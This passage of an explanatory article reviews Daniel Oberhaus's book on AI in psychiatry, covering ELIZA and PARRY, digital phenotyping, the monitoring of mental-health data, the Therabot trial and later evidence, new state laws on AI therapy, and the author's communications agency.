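People confided in Weizenbaum's program anyway. He reported that his secretary, after a few moments at the keyboard, asked him to leave the room. He was troubled that some users forgot they were not talking to a person, and more troubled that others knew it was a program and still talked about their private lives. He came to think that accepting such a program as good enough would turn human healers into information processors too. According to *The Limits of Computation*, he wanted limits on what people ask computers to do and objected to a machine's pretense of sympathy.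 He also foresaw that people would find it hard to contest a computer's decision.

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby trained in medicine at Yale and worked as a psychoanalyst, but he left psychoanalysis because he thought it lacked scientific rigor. His program, PARRY, simulated a paranoid patient. Colby based it on Silvan Tomkins's theory that paranoia is a defense against shame, and he hoped that researchers could use simulated patients to test theories of mental illness without experimenting on real patients. Trainee therapists could also practice on PARRY.

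Both programs were on show in 1972 at the first International Conference on Computer Communication, which introduced the public to ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. Visitors could use 36 terminals connected to 29 machines to try chess, air traffic control, DOCTOR or PARRY. Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, also linked the two chatbots so that DOCTOR, the therapist, could interview PARRY, the patient. Oberhaus spoke to Cerf for the book and prints the whole conversation between the chatbots, which he calls nonsense.

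Building PARRY gave Colby doubts of his own, because he needed a theory of how an illness worked to simulate it, and psychiatry had few theories precise enough to program. Research in the 1970s was also undermining confidence that psychiatrists could diagnose patients consistently. Colby still wanted computer therapists. Better science could in principle have removed his doubts but not Weizenbaum's, because even a perfectly accurate machine would only imitate caring.

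Oberhaus mostly sides with Colby. He says he would welcome AI therapy if it worked, which Weizenbaum would not have said. His main complaint is that psychiatry still lacks the theory Colby needed. The second half of his argument, about surveillance, is closer to Weizenbaum's.

### Digital phenotyping and swipe psychiatry

An outpatient might see a psychiatrist for an hour a week. The psychiatrist knows about the rest of the week only what the patient remembers and chooses to report. Digital phenotyping is meant to fill this gap with clues from the patient's own devices, such as typing speed, scrolling, movement, call records and tone of voice. The content of what the patient types need not matter. Researchers at the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health give the example of someone recovering from major surgery who at first sends only short texts, such as "yes" or "doing OK", and then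 sends longer and more frequent ones as they get better.

The short texts in this example might mean pain, depression, a busy week or a dull correspondent, and the phone records them the same way in each case. Oberhaus says that measurement keeps improving while nobody knows what they are measuring. Since typing speed might prove crucial or useless, developers collect whatever they can and look for correlations. They also have a reason to collect data all the time, because a crisis could come at any hour.

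Insel left government to pursue the idea at Google and then co-founded a start-up, Mindstrong, that raised $100 million. It closed in 2023 without giving a reason. Oberhaus suspects that the method did not work, since the company never published convincing results. That is a reasonable suspicion, but companies also fail because they lack customers. Oberhaus does not dismiss the approach altogether, and Drayson notes that he cites studies in which smartphone data showed promise for detecting depression.

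He is harsher about software that claims to read emotions from faces. In the 1960s a psychologist took photographs of faces to Papua New Guinea and asked people with little outside contact which emotion each one showed. Their answers matched Western ones, but they had only a handful of emotions to choose from. Oberhaus compares this to a multiple-choice test, which can hide the answers people would have given in their own words. The resulting index of expressions nevertheless became a basis for early emotion-recognition software, and some of its developers hoped to move on to psychiatric diagnosis. The armband he had described calmly on the radio in 2017 similarly relied on inferring feelings from the body.

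Oberhaus calls the wider practice of diagnosing and influencing people through their use of phones and apps "swipe psychiatry", though some publicity for the book calls it "swipe psychology". The influence is possible because a device that detects a low mood can also change what its owner sees next. Oberhaus borrows the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of the extended phenotype, which holds that an organism's effects on its surroundings, such as a beaver's dam, belong to its biology as much as its body does. He argues that if digital platforms are now part of the human environment, whoever controls them has some power to change the people who use them. He moves too quickly from beaver dams to news feeds, and his conclusion does not need the comparison. The way apps hold people's attention already shows that platforms affect behavior, although it falls well short of showing that they can treat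 or cause a mental disorder.

Oberhaus expects a "psychiatric surveillance economy" to follow, a variant of what the scholar Shoshana Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism. Companies and institutions would monitor the moods and behavior of everybody, including people who never asked for treatment. His best-known example is Facebook, whose software looks for signs of suicide risk among its American users. It does not do so in the European Union, because of privacy rules. Oberhaus complains that the company publishes no data that would let outsiders judge whether the system prevents suicides.

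Schools and colleges run similar software, and he also lists offices, prisons and courthouses. A teenager who writes "I'm going to kill myself" after failing an exam may mean it or may be exaggerating. Even a good program would raise many false alarms, because real emergencies are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 students were in danger and a program classified 95 percent of students in both groups correctly, it would flag 95 students who were in danger and 4,995 who were not. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an alert leads to, since a quiet word with a counselor is much easier on a student than a visit from the police. Oberhaus does not accept that the chance of saving one life justifies the monitoring, because nobody has shown that it saves lives.

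The large technology companies have been hesitant. Apple, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have all explored mental health projects, such as detecting depression from smartwatch data, but they have started and stopped when the evidence was disappointing or controversy seemed likely. Microsoft, for example, dropped a program on emotion recognition.

Crisis Text Line, an American nonprofit that counsels people by text message, used AI to move the people at greatest risk to the front of the queue. Oberhaus calls the software very effective. The harm came from how the nonprofit shared its data. It took a stake in a company that its founder had started, and in exchange let the company train customer service software on the conversations. The data was anonymized, but Oberhaus considers this weak protection because researchers can often work out who people are. He says the people who had texted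 for help neither knew nor agreed, and that a psychiatrist who did the same would lose their license.

All this explains the book's subtitle, *How Artificial Intelligence Made the World an Asylum*. In the 19th century, reformers tried to turn asylums from places of confinement into places of healing. They had some success for a few decades, until too many patients arrived and the asylums went back to confining people. Oberhaus fears that the same will happen with digital systems. The comparison is loose, because software doesn't run out of room as asylums did, or physically confine anyone. It works better as a warning that an institution can keep watching people long after it has stopped helping them.

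Despite the apparent tension, it can both be true that these systems cannot identify mental disorders and that they could control whole populations, as long as the second claim does not depend on the technology working as advertised. A bad diagnosis can still go on a student's record, and an app can push its users toward something without understanding them.

### What he would change

Oberhaus devotes a chapter to remedies, of which clinical trials matter most for psychiatry. Companies can release apps to the public without approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of drugs and medical devices, if they avoid calling them therapists. Scientific American reported that the agency also relaxed its enforcement for digital treatments in 2020 because of the pandemic. Oberhaus found it strange that anyone could download the chatbot Woebot while its makers were still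 seeking FDA approval for it as a medical product.

He also wants trials with a fair comparison. One company advertised large benefits for depressed students, but the study behind the claim had about 50 participants, lasted two weeks and compared the chatbot with a government pamphlet. Other specialists share his concern. A trial designer told KFF Health News that there was no good evidence that therapy chatbots work, and Torous (2025) called for a new generation of clinical investigation.

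Oberhaus's second remedy is explainable algorithms. A psychiatrist has to tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis, and the patient can disagree or see someone else. Oberhaus would hold software to the same standard. He worries that psychiatrists will come to trust a program's recommendation over their own judgment, as he says some radiologists already do, and then be unable to explain the treatment they prescribe. This proposal fits less well with the rest of his argument. If psychiatrists do not know what causes depression, they can explain a diagnosis only by its symptoms, and a program that listed the symptoms it had detected would meet the same standard without being any more valid. The list would at least give patients something to dispute, which would address part of Weizenbaum's old worry.

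Oberhaus also proposes open data, which would let researchers check developers' claims, and public registries, which would show which systems are in use. Accountability laws would settle who is responsible when a program's advice leads to harm. He also asks companies and governments to commit to privacy and security. HIPAA, the American medical privacy law, binds therapists but does not cover many wellness apps, even when people give them the same information.

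He concedes much of the case for the technology. By his figures, around two-thirds of American counties have no practicing psychiatrist, and many people who could pay for therapy still cannot find it or are ashamed to look. He cites a 2014 study, supported by the Pentagon's research agency, in which people disclosed more to an on-screen interviewer when they believed that no human was behind it, which may be a first step toward recovery. He also thinks that cognitive behavioral therapy suits software well, because it teaches patients definite techniques for changing how they think and act. He says it would be "phenomenal" if somebody proved that a chatbot could deliver it effectively. Meanwhile, he does not tell people who find chatbots helpful to stop using them, just as he would not tell them to stop taking pills that a psychiatrist had prescribed.

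## Reviews, later evidence and his work for technology start-ups

### Reviews and interviews

Six weeks before *The Silicon Shrink* came out, Kirkus Reviews called it "eye-opening". The reviewer read it as a cautionary tale and noted that Oberhaus allows that machines might do some good in psychiatry later.

Drayson wrote at more length in June 2025 for Leonardo, a journal about art, science and technology. She found the book "a very useful primer" and compared its warnings to those of Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who had worried about systems too crude for what they were supposed to control. She thought a note that Oberhaus found after his sister's death summed up the book's message. His sister had drawn a pile of her diagnoses and other suspected causes of her illness, and written beside it that no one knew what it was.

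Drayson's main reservation was that Oberhaus could have taken his argument further. She thought the book made too little of how often people use a technology in ways that surprise its inventors, as Weizenbaum's users did when they confided in ELIZA. She also wondered whether AI might help people in quite different ways, perhaps by giving them feedback that builds self-awareness, but she thought it unfair to expect him to cover that too. Neither she nor the Kirkus reviewer tested the book's claims about psychiatry itself.

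Oberhaus also discussed the book on podcasts and on radio, including *Is AI running the asylum?* on KPCW in Utah. On TWiT on June 4, 2025, he acknowledged part of the gap that Drayson noticed. He said that people seem to form relationships with chatbots very naturally, and that the book does not go far into why. His barber had only just discovered ChatGPT and was already using it for therapy almost every day. A woman at a book festival had told him that her husband refused therapy for years, but that talking to ChatGPT had made him willing to see a human therapist. If this happens often, it is a real benefit that does not depend on the software diagnosing anybody.

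Oberhaus was not quite consistent about how far his objection to AI in psychiatry goes. At the start of the interview he agreed with the host that people should not use AI for psychotherapy, and extended this to all of psychiatry. About half an hour later he said he did not think people should simply stop using it, and that some were definitely benefiting. The two statements are compatible if he objects to companies and institutions rolling out the technology and not to individuals choosing to use it, but he did not make that distinction clearly.

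His demand for evidence was more consistent. He told SecureTalk that psychiatry embraces a supposed cure every few decades, and listed lobotomy, electric shocks, drugs and now AI. The list is unfair to electroconvulsive therapy, which doctors still use for severe depression. He wanted to know whether the latest cure works, whether it is safe, and whether it is better than what patients already have. He said he did not know, but his personal guess on each question was "probably not".

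On TWiT he said that companies would publicize good results if they had them. He said no data showed that a chatbot is better than nothing, and he asks people who tell him it is to prove it. He compared their reasoning to the politician's fallacy, in which something must be done, this is something, and therefore we must do it.

### The Therabot trial

His claim that nobody had shown a chatbot to be better than nothing was already out of date. In March 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College had published a trial of Therabot, a chatbot they had been developing since 2019. It was the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026). Earlier therapy chatbots mostly followed decision trees written by programmers, whereas Therabot composes replies with a large language model that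 the team trained further on therapy dialogues written by experts.

*Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (2025), by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, reports a trial of the chatbot Therabot with 210 adults recruited through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had significant symptoms of depression or generalized anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 of them to use Therabot and put the other 104 on a waiting list for eight weeks. During the first four weeks, the Therabot group received a daily prompt to talk to the chatbot. After that, use was optional.

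The researchers measured depression with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 27, on which doctors consider a five-point drop meaningful for a patient. Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025) reported that after four weeks, scores had dropped by an average of 6.13 points in the Therabot group and 2.63 on the waiting list. After eight weeks, the drops were 7.93 and 4.22, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Because people on the waiting list also improved, only the difference of about three and a half points can be credited to Therabot. Symptoms of anxiety and eating disorders also improved more in the Therabot group.

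Therabot outperformed a waiting list, which is close to no treatment, so Oberhaus's strongest claim about the missing data no longer holds. The trial is much weaker evidence on whether a chatbot is as good as a human therapist, because it had no comparison group receiving human therapy. Participants also knew which group they were in, and those who got the chatbot may have expected to feel better. Around 27 percent of participants were already receiving other treatment. Therabot's users rated their bond with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist, but those ratings don't measure recovery. Heinz and colleagues themselves called for a trial comparing Therabot with the same amount of in-person therapy.

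The depression questionnaire has one question for each of the DSM's nine symptoms, but Oberhaus's objection to the manual matters little here because a lower score means that people reported fewer or milder symptoms, whatever their condition should be called.

The trial's safety result depends as much on the staff as on the chatbot. Trained people read every reply after Therabot had sent it. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as a user expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected the chatbot 13 times for inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. Users sent roughly 26,000 messages, so bad replies were rare. But people who confide in ChatGPT at home have no such team, so the trial cannot show that doing so is safe.

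### Trials and reviews since

Therabot's results look unusually good beside those of older chatbots. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions*, a review of earlier reviews, includes a pooled analysis of 18 studies with 3,477 participants. On average, chatbots reduced depression by 0.26 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.19, compared with whatever the other group received. An effect of 0.26 means the typical chatbot user was better off than about 60 percent of the comparison group. Therabot's effect on anxiety after four weeks was 0.84, which corresponds to about 80 percent, although its trial had so few participants that the true figure could be much lower.

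The pooled analysis also concluded that chatbots reduce depression about as much as face-to-face therapy over four to eight weeks. Its evidence cannot support that, because the comparison groups mostly received books or information, waited, or got no treatment, and none was set up specifically to receive face-to-face therapy. Oberhaus made the same complaint about the company that had tested its chatbot against a government pamphlet.

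Some researchers have since chosen more demanding comparisons. In *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 185 adults to a therapy chatbot, ordinary ChatGPT or assessments alone. This design can help show whether a therapy chatbot has any benefit beyond that of a general chatbot, such as the one Oberhaus's barber uses. But this was a pilot study, and with about 60 people in each group it would usually fail to detect an effect as small as 0.26.

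Companies have also published more than Oberhaus's complaint suggests. Researchers from the London company Limbic worked with academics to run the randomized trial reported in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026). The trial was about engagement, though, and people can engage with a program for weeks without getting better.

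The most recent review is from November 2026. In *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026) described the chatbots' effectiveness as uncertain. They had searched nine databases, most recently that August, and had only ten studies to analyze, which is few for a treatment that anybody with a phone can download. The review supports Oberhaus's complaint that the data is missing, but not his guess that the technology probably does not work.

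He may also have been wrong about which part of therapy is easiest to automate. He thinks cognitive behavioral therapy suits software because it consists of definite techniques. In 2026, psychology researchers scored a chatbot's live therapy sessions on a scale used for human therapists. The chatbot showed remarkable empathy but could not consistently adapt the techniques to the person it was talking to (Dolan, 2026, *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*). Knowing the techniques is evidently easier than deciding what a particular patient needs. Weizenbaum would have disliked the chatbot's empathy, because he objected to convincing shows of sympathy by machines.

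### Predicting depression from phones

Oberhaus's claims about digital phenotyping are better supported. In 2024, shortly before his book came out, Daniel Adler of Cornell University and colleagues published an analysis of smartphone data from 650 people, a larger and more diverse group than in previous studies. The data covered movement, phone use and sleep, and the participants also filled in a depression questionnaire. The researchers built models like those in other recent studies to predict significant depression from the phone data.

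The best model was only moderately accurate, according to *Smartphone Data May Not Reliably Predict Depression Risk in Diverse Groups*, a summary by NIMH, the government institute that Insel once ran. Its errors also differed between groups. The model tended to rate people at higher risk if they were older, female, Black, unemployed or on a low income, and at lower risk if they were younger, male, white, employed or well paid.

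Part of the trouble was that the same behavior accompanied different moods in different groups. Using a phone more in the morning was linked to a lower risk of depression among people aged 18 to 25 but a higher risk among those aged 65 to 74. In the model, moving around more counted as a good sign, but among people who were poor, uninsured or on disability it was linked to more depression.

These results support Oberhaus's complaint that developers do not know what they are measuring. Phone data still have some value, because even a moderately accurate model has found some pattern in them. Adler and colleagues suggested building models for narrower groups, and thought that a model trained on one person's data over time might do better. That could well be true, but it would require collecting the person's data for a long time, so better accuracy would mean more of the monitoring that Oberhaus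 fears.

### New rules for AI therapy

Jacob Ward, a technology journalist who helped interview Oberhaus on TWiT, concluded from the book that the field needed enforceable standards. He warned that a budget bill then before Congress would stop American states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed that provision in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

Illinois went furthest with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which the governor signed in August 2025. The act prohibits companies from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may use AI for administrative work and some other support, but they may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own or hold therapeutic conversations with clients. The law is stricter than anything Oberhaus proposed, because it makes no exception for a chatbot that has proved itself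 in trials, which he would welcome. It also leaves much of his original complaint unaddressed, since people can still confide in a general chatbot that nobody advertises as a therapist.

A Utah law from the same year is closer to his proposals on privacy. It requires suppliers of mental health chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and it restricts the sale and sharing of users' personal health information. It would make it harder for those companies to repeat an arrangement like Crisis Text Line's. He would also like companies to have to run a clinical trial before releasing a product, which the law does not require.

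### Strange Mind and HAUS

Oberhaus wrote Strange Mind, a site on AI and mental health, while at Wired, according to his Falling Walls profile. By February 2025 he was describing science and technology reporting as his "first career". SecureTalk introduced him that month as the founder and chief executive of HAUS, a communications agency for deep tech companies.

This is almost certainly the New York agency that also calls itself The Deep Tech Agency, since the name, city and line of work match. It offers start-ups public relations, branding and web design, according to Deep Tech Week's *HAUS*, which was current in May 2026. Its clients are venture-backed companies that sell to other businesses. It was founded in 2022 and has 11 to 50 employees, according to Populer's *HAUS*. The marketing analytics firm Haus is a different company, founded by a former Google data scientist, according to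 Haus' *Zach Epstein*.

Oberhaus used to cover many of the agency's sectors as a reporter, including aerospace, energy and AI. He has both criticized technology companies and worked for them. If the founding date is right, he was doing both for more than two years before *The Silicon Shrink* appeared. The two roles don't contradict each other, because in the book he objects to using AI in psychiatry, and he has said that he wants the technology to succeed there. The agency's list of sectors includes biotech and pharmaceuticals but not mental health. The names of its AI clients would help readers judge his independence better than the list of sectors does.
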